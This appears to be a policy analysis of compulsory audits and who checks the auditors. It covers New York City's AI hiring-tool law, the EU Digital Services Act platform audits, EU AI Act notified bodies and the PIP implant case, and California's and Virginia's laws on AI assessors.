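New York City's AI hiring law covers a tool only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that gives the tool's score a weight of 40%, an interview 30% and a written test 30% therefore needs an audit. If the employer drops the written test and gives the interview 60%, it doesn't need one, even though the tool's score still counts for 40%.

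For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other practitioners who worked with the law. Those who knew how the city drafted it said vendors and large employers had lobbied to weaken this definition. Job applicants have no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that it falls outside the law.

### What researchers found

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) tested the law from a job seeker's position. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students looked for audits and notices from 391 employers, mostly companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates or offered many internships. The students spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. The researchers then checked the results and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed.

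The researchers found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with job openings in New York at the time, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit. The true share among employers of this kind may be lower, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included companies they already knew had posted audits.

A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may not use such a tool or may have decided that its tool is outside the definition. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not those that break the law.

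More audits appeared later, though not many. By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had found 44 reports covering 116 audits. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no public register and some employers overwrote old reports by posting new ones at the same web address.

Nearly all the impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but auditors interviewed for *Auditing Work* said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level. Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. One employer removed a report with poor ratios for two groups before the students began their search, and did not answer when the researchers asked about it.

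Employers have a clear financial reason to hide a bad result. At the top rate of $1,500 a day, one violation costs at most $547,500 a year. An employer that puts the chance of such a fine at 1% would expect to lose about $5,500 by withholding the audit. If it publishes the audit, it may hand a rejected applicant's lawyer evidence of discrimination. (The law doesn't make clear whether each applicant counts as a separate violation, which would raise the cost considerably.)

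The law makes the employer responsible for the audit, but the vendor often has the data, and auditors told Groves and colleagues that vendors were reluctant to share it. Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, though the rules forbid this. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants were women because half the population is. Some employers had another department of their own company do the audit and called it independent, which seems to conflict with the requirement for an outside expert.

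The law had some good effects. Auditors said it led clients to document their tools and include more staff in discussions about how to use them. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs. That helped applicants only if the recruiters who replaced the tool are less biased than it was, and the law does not require employers to measure recruiters' bias.

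### What the city did about it

The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, described its method to the City Council as an "education-first approach" in *Advocacy Testimony Impact of Automation Intro 1066*. In a December 2025 review of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective".

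The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools, according to the local news site Hoodline (2026). This number is a poor measure of how many employers broke the law. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, DLA Piper reports. Applicants also can't complain about a tool unless they know one was used.

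The department had also checked the audits that 32 companies had posted, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and the way companies had posted the results. Because these companies had posted audits at all, they were probably among the more careful ones.

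*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, two consultants at a firm that sells these audits, describes the city's reply. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to track complaints properly, get technical help from the city's technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. It argued that its resources were limited and that it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, though the second argument is weak because the department had hardly looked for any.

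The city has become more active in 2026 under a new mayor. The department has a larger budget, more staff, and a research and analytics division, and its commissioner, Sam Levine, used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's warning to clients, lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities and advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that Levine wants to regulate AI partly by enforcing existing laws. A bill introduced in the spring would create a city office to take complaints about AI and recommend enforcement. It is not clear that any of this has yet led to a penalty under Local Law 144.

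### The audits of large online platforms

The European Commission decides which companies must be audited under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It designates the platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on whether the company met its duties. If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the auditor must recommend improvements, and the company must report how it will make them or explain why it won't.

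Most of the auditors came from firms such as EY, Deloitte, KPMG and FTI Consulting. *DSA Audits*, published by a research project called the DSA Observatory that tracks the law, notes that these firms mainly have experience in financial and sustainability reporting. It expresses doubt that this prepares them to judge how a platform works in practice.

In the first round, every platform except Wikipedia (18 of 19) received a negative overall opinion, according to Compact's *From regulation to reality*. Failing one duty is enough to make the overall opinion negative, so these results look harsher than they are. KPMG's *2024/2025 Digital Services Act Audit Report Analysis* (2026), which seems to count each duty separately, reports that only 11% of opinions in that round were negative. A platform with 30 duties and an independent 11% chance of failing each would have a 97% chance of failing at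 least one.

Auditors were much more lenient about the law's broadest duties. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as harm to elections or to children. Only X received any negative opinions on these two articles. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025), which reviewed all 19 reports, found that auditors mostly checked only whether the platform had a documented process for assessing risks and had linked each risk to a countermeasure. A platform could therefore list eating disorders among teenagers as a risk, name its parental controls as the countermeasure and pass, even if hardly any parents used them.

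The Commission's audit rules contributed to this by having each platform supply the benchmarks for its own audit. Under the copy of the rules on Eurlexa, an auditor who criticises a benchmark can still give a "positive with comments" opinion, so a platform can pass with a low benchmark. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) describes the published benchmarks as among the more useful parts of the reports, since readers can at least see what the auditor was measuring against.

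X's *2025 BDO audit implementation report* shows how a company can pass part of an audit on procedure alone. Platforms must cooperate in good faith with outside bodies that settle their disputes with users. The accounting firm BDO found that X had a process for this but saw no case in which X had used it. BDO still gave X a "positive with comments" opinion and made no recommendation.

### Did the platforms improve?

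The second round of audits, published in late 2025, covered 23 platforms. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026) counts 19 negative opinions. Stripchat received a positive opinion and Snapchat a positive one with comments, while Temu and XNXX had not yet published their reports. For individual duties, however, KPMG found that negative opinions fell from 11% to 6% and fully positive ones rose from 72% to 79%.

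This is the best sign in either mandate that audits led companies to fix things, though KPMG performs such audits and benefits if they appear to work. Some of the improvement may also have come from easier benchmarks. The form companies use to respond to their auditors has a space for benchmark changes, so a company can address a criticism by changing either its conduct or the benchmark. KPMG also reported that many platforms still had trouble with the same duties as the year before, including those covering terms and conditions and systems for reporting illegal content.

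The platforms were also under pressure from the Commission, which can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million after an investigation it had opened two years earlier. The audits did not prompt that investigation, because it began before the first audit reports appeared. The platforms may have made some of the improvements that KPMG counted more out of fear of the Commission than because of the auditors.

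### Are compulsory audits weak in themselves?

Auditors gave 18 out of 19 platforms a negative opinion, even though the platforms, like the companies in New York, chose and paid them. The New York record is therefore not enough to show that compulsory audits will always disappoint when companies hire their own auditors. Auditors' behaviour evidently depends a good deal on the rules they work under, as it did in Gujarat.

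New York's law differed from the platform audits in ways that plausibly explain much of its failure. Employers could decide for themselves that the law did not cover them, they could hide a bad audit without anyone noticing, and the regulator barely checked. These flaws are not inherent in auditing, and the city could correct most of them by covering every tool that scores or ranks applicants, keeping a public register of audits and inspecting some employers at random.

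The pessimistic view is more convincing about systemic risk. The platform audits had compulsory coverage and a powerful regulator, but auditors still mostly checked documents under Articles 34 and 35. An auditor can't show that a platform has done too little to protect children if nobody has said how much is enough. Stricter enforcement alone would probably produce longer documents. To fix this, the Commission would have to set benchmarks itself, or judge the substance of each platform's measures and leave auditors to establish the facts.

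Neither mandate produces data that can show whether the people it was meant to protect are better off. New York's impact ratios come from a small, self-selected group of employers, so they reveal almost nothing about discrimination across the city, and auditors can issue fewer negative opinions without any reduction in harm. New York could have learned much more by first requiring audits for a random half of large employers and comparing whom the two groups hired.

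### Which weaknesses do the new laws repeat?

Illinois's SB 315 and the EU AI Act avoid some of these weaknesses and repeat others.

| Weakness in the earlier mandates | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Employers decide whether the law covers them (New York) | Mostly avoided: the law uses numerical thresholds, but outsiders can't easily check how much computing a developer used | Partly repeated: a provider may conclude that a listed system is not high-risk, unless it profiles people |
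| Audits examine only a narrow kind of harm (New York) | Repeated: the audit concerns catastrophic risk | Avoided: the requirements cover health, safety and fundamental rights |
| A bad result need not change anything (New York) | Partly repeated: breaking the framework can bring a penalty, but the developer sets its own limits | Avoided where a certificate is compulsory, since the provider can't sell without one |
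| The vendor has the data but not the duty (New York) | Avoided: the duty falls on the developer | Mostly avoided: the duty falls on the provider, who may still depend on another company's model |
| The company supplies the benchmarks (platforms) | Repeated | Partly repeated until the missing standards are finished |
| The company chooses its auditor (both) | Repeated | Normally repeated |
| Reports are hard to find or missing (New York) | Partly repeated: developers must publish a report but can redact it | Worse: nobody has to publish the notified body's reasons |
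| The regulator waits for complaints (New York) | Unknown until audits begin in 2028 | Unknown, and many national authorities are not yet in place |

New York requires outside audits of hiring tools, but employers can easily exclude their tools from the requirement. The EU AI Act corrects that mistake but doesn't require outside audits. Under the Act, software that ranks applicants by their personal data will normally count as profiling, so its provider can't escape the Act's requirements by arguing that recruiters give the ranking little weight.

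Illinois has an advantage that New York lacked, because few companies are large enough to need an audit. If one of them publishes no report in 2028, journalists and rival developers will notice at once. Disputes over coverage are likely only near the thresholds, for instance if a developer says it trained its largest model with slightly fewer than 10^26 operations. The state could settle such disputes by requiring developers near the threshold to submit their computing records.

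The platform audits are a closer guide to what the Illinois reports may look like. If auditors treat the vaguer promises in a developer's framework the way the platforms' auditors treated Articles 34 and 35, they will confirm only that the developer has a documented process. The state should therefore have technical staff re-examine a sample of the audits, including some with favourable conclusions. When New York's Comptroller did this, the number of suspected violations rose from one to at least 17.

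## Who checks the assessors, and who is liable when they are wrong?

In the EU, national authorities and the Commission can suspend a notified body or end its designation, and each body must carry liability insurance. Whether someone harmed by a wrongly certified AI system can sue the certifier depends on national law. The closest precedent, a scandal over French breast implants, suggests such a claim could succeed but might take many years. The US barely supervises AI auditors yet. California will require some AI auditors to register from 2029, Virginia has ordered a study of licensing, and Illinois's audits will begin in 2028 without a register or disciplinary board for the auditors.

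### How the EU supervises notified bodies

Most notified bodies will answer first to their national accreditation body. Jacobs and colleagues point out that each member state has only one. EU law forbids these bodies to compete with one another, and a testing company must normally use the one in its own country, so it can't shop around for a lenient accreditor.

The notifying authority that designated the body must also monitor it. Under *Article 36*, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Act, an authority with sufficient reason to think a body is failing in its duties must investigate without delay and let the body respond. If the authority confirms the failure, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. The body must then tell the providers concerned within ten days.

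Those providers may already have sold systems that relied on its certificates. The authority must report on the affected certificates within three months and make the body suspend or withdraw any it should not have issued. Other certificates can remain valid for nine months after a body loses its designation if an authority in the provider's country confirms there is no risk and another notified body immediately takes over responsibility. This prevents a hospital from losing a safe scanner because the scanner's certifier misbehaved. But if only two bodies can assess that kind of scanner, the second may not have time to take on the first one's clients, and the authority may hesitate to withdraw a bad certifier's designation.

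The European Commission can step in when a national authority protects its own country's certifier. *Article 37*, on the Commission's website, requires it to investigate where there are reasons to doubt a certifier's competence. If the certifier falls short, the Commission asks the member state to correct this, and can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself if the state does not. The weak point is detection, because a lenient certifier's clients are satisfied and unlikely to report it.

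Member states must also provide for fines on notified bodies, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. *Article 31* in the European Commission's consolidated text requires each body to take out "appropriate liability insurance", unless the state assumes the liability or does the assessment itself. The article sets no minimum amount of cover. An insurer that expected claims might charge careless bodies more, which would be a useful form of supervision. But insurers will expect few claims if victims can seldom win.

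### One lenient body is enough

A certificate from any notified body is valid throughout the EU, so certification is only as strict as the most lenient body providers can find. Suppose ten bodies can assess face-recognition systems. Nine of them wrongly approve 5% of the unsafe systems they examine, and the tenth approves 50%. If providers chose at random, 9.5% of unsafe systems would get a certificate. If every provider with doubts about its own system went to the tenth body, it would certify half of the unsafe ones, even though no body had lowered its standards.

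A case from medical devices shows that this is a practical worry. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant modelled on a type that had harmed patients and found a notified body willing to approve it.

Some providers will prefer a strict assessor because careful buyers trust it more, but this requires buyers to know which assessors are strict. A four-digit number beside the CE mark identifies the notified body, and few people will know whose number it is. Authorities could help by publishing how often each body refuses a certificate and by retesting a random sample of the systems it approves. A low refusal rate is weak evidence of leniency, since a body may attract good applicants, but a low rate and failed retests together would be a good reason to investigate.

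### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women. From 1997, TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified PIP's quality system and examined the implants' design file. The file described an approved medical gel, but PIP filled many of the implants with cheaper industrial silicone.

TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to the factory between 1998 and 2008, so PIP had time to hide the industrial silicone and the records that mentioned it. The assessors never examined the company's business records or had an implant tested. French government inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation the same month. A court later sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison.

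PIP could not pay its victims, so many of them sued TÜV Rheinland, which argued that PIP had deceived it as well. One victim, Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had received her implants in 2008, sued for €40,000. The German courts asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body had to do under the medical device rules of the time. In *Schmitt* (C-219/15), decided in February 2017, the Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or inspect business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not comply.

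The Court also held that notified bodies' work is meant to protect patients, but that national law decides when a careless body must compensate them. Schmitt lost in Germany that June because the courts had found no sign that TÜV Rheinland had received such a warning. In another woman's case in 2020, the German Federal Court of Justice accepted that patients can in principle claim damages from a notified body.

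French courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. A commercial court in Toulon found it liable in 2013, an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this in 2015, and France's highest civil court quashed the reversal in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case involving about 2,700 women. PIP's purchasing records were important because they would have shown that it was buying far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

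The *Schmitt* rule alone gives notified bodies an incentive to look at very little, because they will then come across few warnings and seldom have to do more. The French courts reduced this problem by asking what a careful assessor would have noticed. Their approach seems better, though it leaves assessors less sure in advance how much checking is enough.

After the PIP case, the EU changed its medical device rules to require an unannounced visit at least once every five years, with tests of samples. The AI Act requires periodic audits and allows extra tests, but does not provide for unannounced visits. An AI provider could repeat PIP's trick by submitting one version of a model and selling another. Surprise checks that compare the version customers use with a digital fingerprint of the certified one would be a cheap way to catch this.

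The scandal also weakens the argument that reputation keeps assessors honest. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article from the American advocacy group Transparency Coalition, points to the collapse of Arthur Andersen after Enron, but TÜV Rheinland survived and still certifies medical devices.

### Could the victim of a certified AI system sue?

The AI Act gives victims no express right to damages from a notified body. Suppose a certified face-recognition system wrongly identifies a shopper as a known thief, a guard injures her, and the start-up that sold the system is bankrupt. To get damages from the notified body, she would probably have to show that its duties were meant to protect people like her, that it was careless, and that a careful assessment would have prevented the injury.

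*Schmitt* helps her with the first point, because the AI Act also aims to protect people's health, safety and rights. Carelessness is harder to prove when the notified body's reasons are not public. Causation may be even harder to prove. If an acceptable system would have made one false match per 1,000 shoppers and this one made two, there is an even chance she would have been misidentified anyway. PIP's victims had less of this difficulty, since none of them should have received industrial silicone.

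The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, will make it easier to sue the provider, because it treats software as a product and does not require the injured person to prove that the provider was careless. But it does not make notified bodies liable, and it covers losses such as injury and property damage, not discrimination as such. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Suing the certifier will therefore matter most to victims when the company that sold the product has no money, as with PIP. In January 2017 the Toulon court ordered TÜV Rheinland to make provisional payments of €3,000 each to about 20,000 women, or €60 million in total. TÜV Rheinland appealed. Regulators should consider sums like this when they decide what insurance is "appropriate".

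American courts have been wary of making assessors liable to people who did not hire them. In *Ultramares* (1931), New York's highest court refused to let a lender sue an accounting firm for a merely negligent audit, partly because the number of people who might rely on an audit has no clear limit. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), however, a California appeals court let a woman who had slipped in her new shoes sue the magazine publisher whose seal of approval had persuaded her to buy them. An AI assessor may face a claim like the one in *Hanberry* if a company advertises the assessor's badge to consumers, but probably not if the assessor only gives the company a confidential report.

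### California's register of auditors

California passed two laws on AI assessors in September 2026. The first requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering.

A covered audit examines the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. The Transparency Coalition therefore overstates the act when it says it bans unregistered people from conducting any AI audit. A laboratory that tests whether a model can help make a pathogen, but gives no view on the company's legal controls, may not need to register. Applicants for registration must describe their services, methods and credentials, but registration is not a licence, and they do not have to pass an examination or prove a minimum level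 of skill.

The act does regulate how registered auditors work. They must assign people with the necessary skills, keep their evidence for ten years, and refuse to audit systems or controls they helped to build. Each report must list any important gaps in the auditor's access. An auditor may not use anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a significant role at the client in the subject of the audit. An earlier version also barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit. The final act bars them from seeking or accepting one only while the audit is under way.

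Anyone can report misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. The agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. Before removing an auditor, it must give them a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. Enforcement depends on complaints, a method that worked badly for New York City's hiring law.

The act treats accountants separately. It deems them to meet its independence standards if they follow their own professional rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. This avoids duplicate rules, but if accounting firms win most of the work, the board will be the main supervisor of AI audits in California, even though it knows more about accounting than about AI.

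### How SB 813 lost its legal shield

The second law, SB 813, provides for recognising especially capable assessors, called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must publish criteria for designating them and procedures for suspending them, for instance over conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses. Hiring one remains voluntary. In July, California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) described a more ambitious plan, in which a new commission would have written safety standards for the AI systems themselves. Under the final law, each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges the applicant.

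The bill's treatment of lawsuits changed even more. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025) shows that the bill was first about occupational therapy and that its author turned it into an AI bill on 26 March 2025. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records the later versions, and California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) dates the switch to a commission to January 2026.

| Version | Who would choose the assessors | Effect in a lawsuit over harm |
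|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | The Attorney General | Certification is a defence to liability for injury or property damage |
| Later in 2025 | The Attorney General | The court presumes that a certified developer took reasonable care, unless the victim shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | No special protection |
| Enacted September 2026 | The Government Operations Agency | An audit to a recognised standard is relevant but not conclusive |

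Suppose a certified chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose of a drug and a patient dies. Under the first version, the developer could have defeated the family's claim by producing its certificate. Under the second, the family could still have won by proving that the developer was careless. Plaintiffs in a negligence case normally have to prove this already, so the presumption was weaker than it sounds, although it might have impressed a jury. It would also have been little help against a product defect claim, which does not always depend on carelessness. Under the law as enacted, the developer can point to its audit, and the family can reply that the audit did not cover medical advice.

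Supporters of a liability shield argue that developers will not pay for strict assessments under a voluntary scheme unless they get some reward. But if certification brings legal protection, a developer that mainly wants the protection will look for the most lenient certifier. If the certifier makes a mistake, the victim can't recover from the developer and may have no claim against the certifier either. California was right to drop the shield while nobody can reliably tell good assessors from bad ones. A future law that restored it should at least make the certifier liable in the developer's place and require the certifier to carry enough insurance to pay victims' claims.

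### Virginia's study

Virginia considered full licensing. As introduced in January, Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) would have required a verification organisation to define an acceptable level of each risk it wanted to check and explain how it would measure that risk. The state's technology agency could then have licensed the organisation for those risks only. The agency would have had to revoke the licence if, among other things, the organisation's methods became obsolete or a system it had verified caused material harm of the kind the organisation was supposed to prevent.

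Revocation after harm would give assessors a strong reason to be careful, but it would also punish them for bad luck. If each verified system had a 1% chance of causing such harm in a year, an assessor with 100 independent clients would have a 63% chance of facing revocation that year. An assessor with one client would have a 1% chance, even if its work were much worse. The bill softened this by letting the agency give an organisation time to fix the problem before revocation. It would be fairer to judge whether the assessor missed something it should have found.

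Legislators replaced the scheme with a study. Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026) directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for verification organisations is feasible, and to examine licensing only if it recommends a framework. The commission's report was due by 1 November 2026. Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), a budget amendment, gives the study $25,000, which is less than the cheapest audit of a frontier developer would cost.

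### Should private regulators compete for clients?

The early versions of SB 813 resemble a scheme that Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the expertise and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that companies lack the legitimacy to regulate themselves. In their scheme, a government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. AI companies must buy the services of one of these regulators, but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government revokes the licence of any that fails to achieve the outcomes.

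This goes further than hiring an auditor, because the private regulator also writes and enforces the detailed rules. It would therefore have a commercial reason to invent better ways to make AI safe. The main objection is that companies would choose the regulator that demands least. Hadfield and Clark would have the government prevent this by checking results, so that regulators can compete on cost and method but not on how much harm they allow.

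Whether that works depends on how often the harm occurs. If a government limits self-driving cars to one serious crash per million miles, a fleet that drives 50 million miles a year should have about 50. A regulator whose clients have 80 will stand out within a year. But if the limit for a catastrophe is a 1 in 1,000 chance per year, and a lax regulator allows 1 in 100, the lax regulator still has a 90% chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, compared with 99% for one that keeps to the limit. The government usually couldn't tell the two apart by their results, so it would have to inspect their methods, which requires much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to let it do without.

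*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) warns, based on a mathematical model, that paying regulators for each violation they catch would discourage them from improving their methods, because AI companies would adapt their behaviour to how hard the regulators looked. The paper recommends that governments instead reward regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have detected. This resembles the Gujarat experiment and likewise requires someone to repeat a sample of the checks.

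Regulatory markets therefore look most promising for frequent, measurable harms such as crashes or billing errors. For catastrophic risk, competition would add pressure on assessors to be lenient, and outcomes would seldom reveal that leniency.

### An oversight board for AI auditors

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms' work and can fine or bar them. It inspects firms on a regular schedule, without waiting for a complaint. It makes yearly inspections of firms that audit more than 100 listed companies and inspects the others at least once every three years.

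In 46% of the audits that the board examined in 2023, its staff found that the auditor had lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion. The figure fell to 39% the next year. The board often picks risky audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower, and an inadequate audit does not mean that the accounts were wrong. But these were established firms with professional licences and detailed standards, and most clients and investors would not have noticed the failings. AI auditors are less established, with less licensing and less detailed standards, so they are unlikely to do better without inspection.

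A similar board for frontier AI could be small, because only a few developers will need audits, and it could review every audit instead of a sample. It would need the right to see the auditor's evidence, including files that never leave the developer's premises. It would also have to recruit from the same few hundred specialists as the developers and the auditors, which creates a risk of leaks. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG learned from former and current employees of the accounting board which of its audits the board planned to inspect, and KPMG staff reworked some of the files in advance. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

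### The overseer needs independence too

A public overseer can also lose its independence to the government. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises the accounting board, removed the board's chair in 2021 and asked the next one to leave in 2025, each time within months of a change of president.

The federal centre that tests AI models, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has less protection than that. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press investigation from November, cites two anonymous former officials who said the centre's officials were asked to report informally to the White House. A month earlier, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials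 to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and technology adviser and the national cyber director.

The centre was already weak. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of the centre's parent institute now runs it on an acting basis. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August. Its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

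Critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which it needs. But the White House has just persuaded six developers to sign its accord, so it has reason to prefer good news about their models. The easiest way for outsiders to notice softened findings would be to compare them with those of METR or the British institute, but they can't do that as long as the centre publishes nothing.
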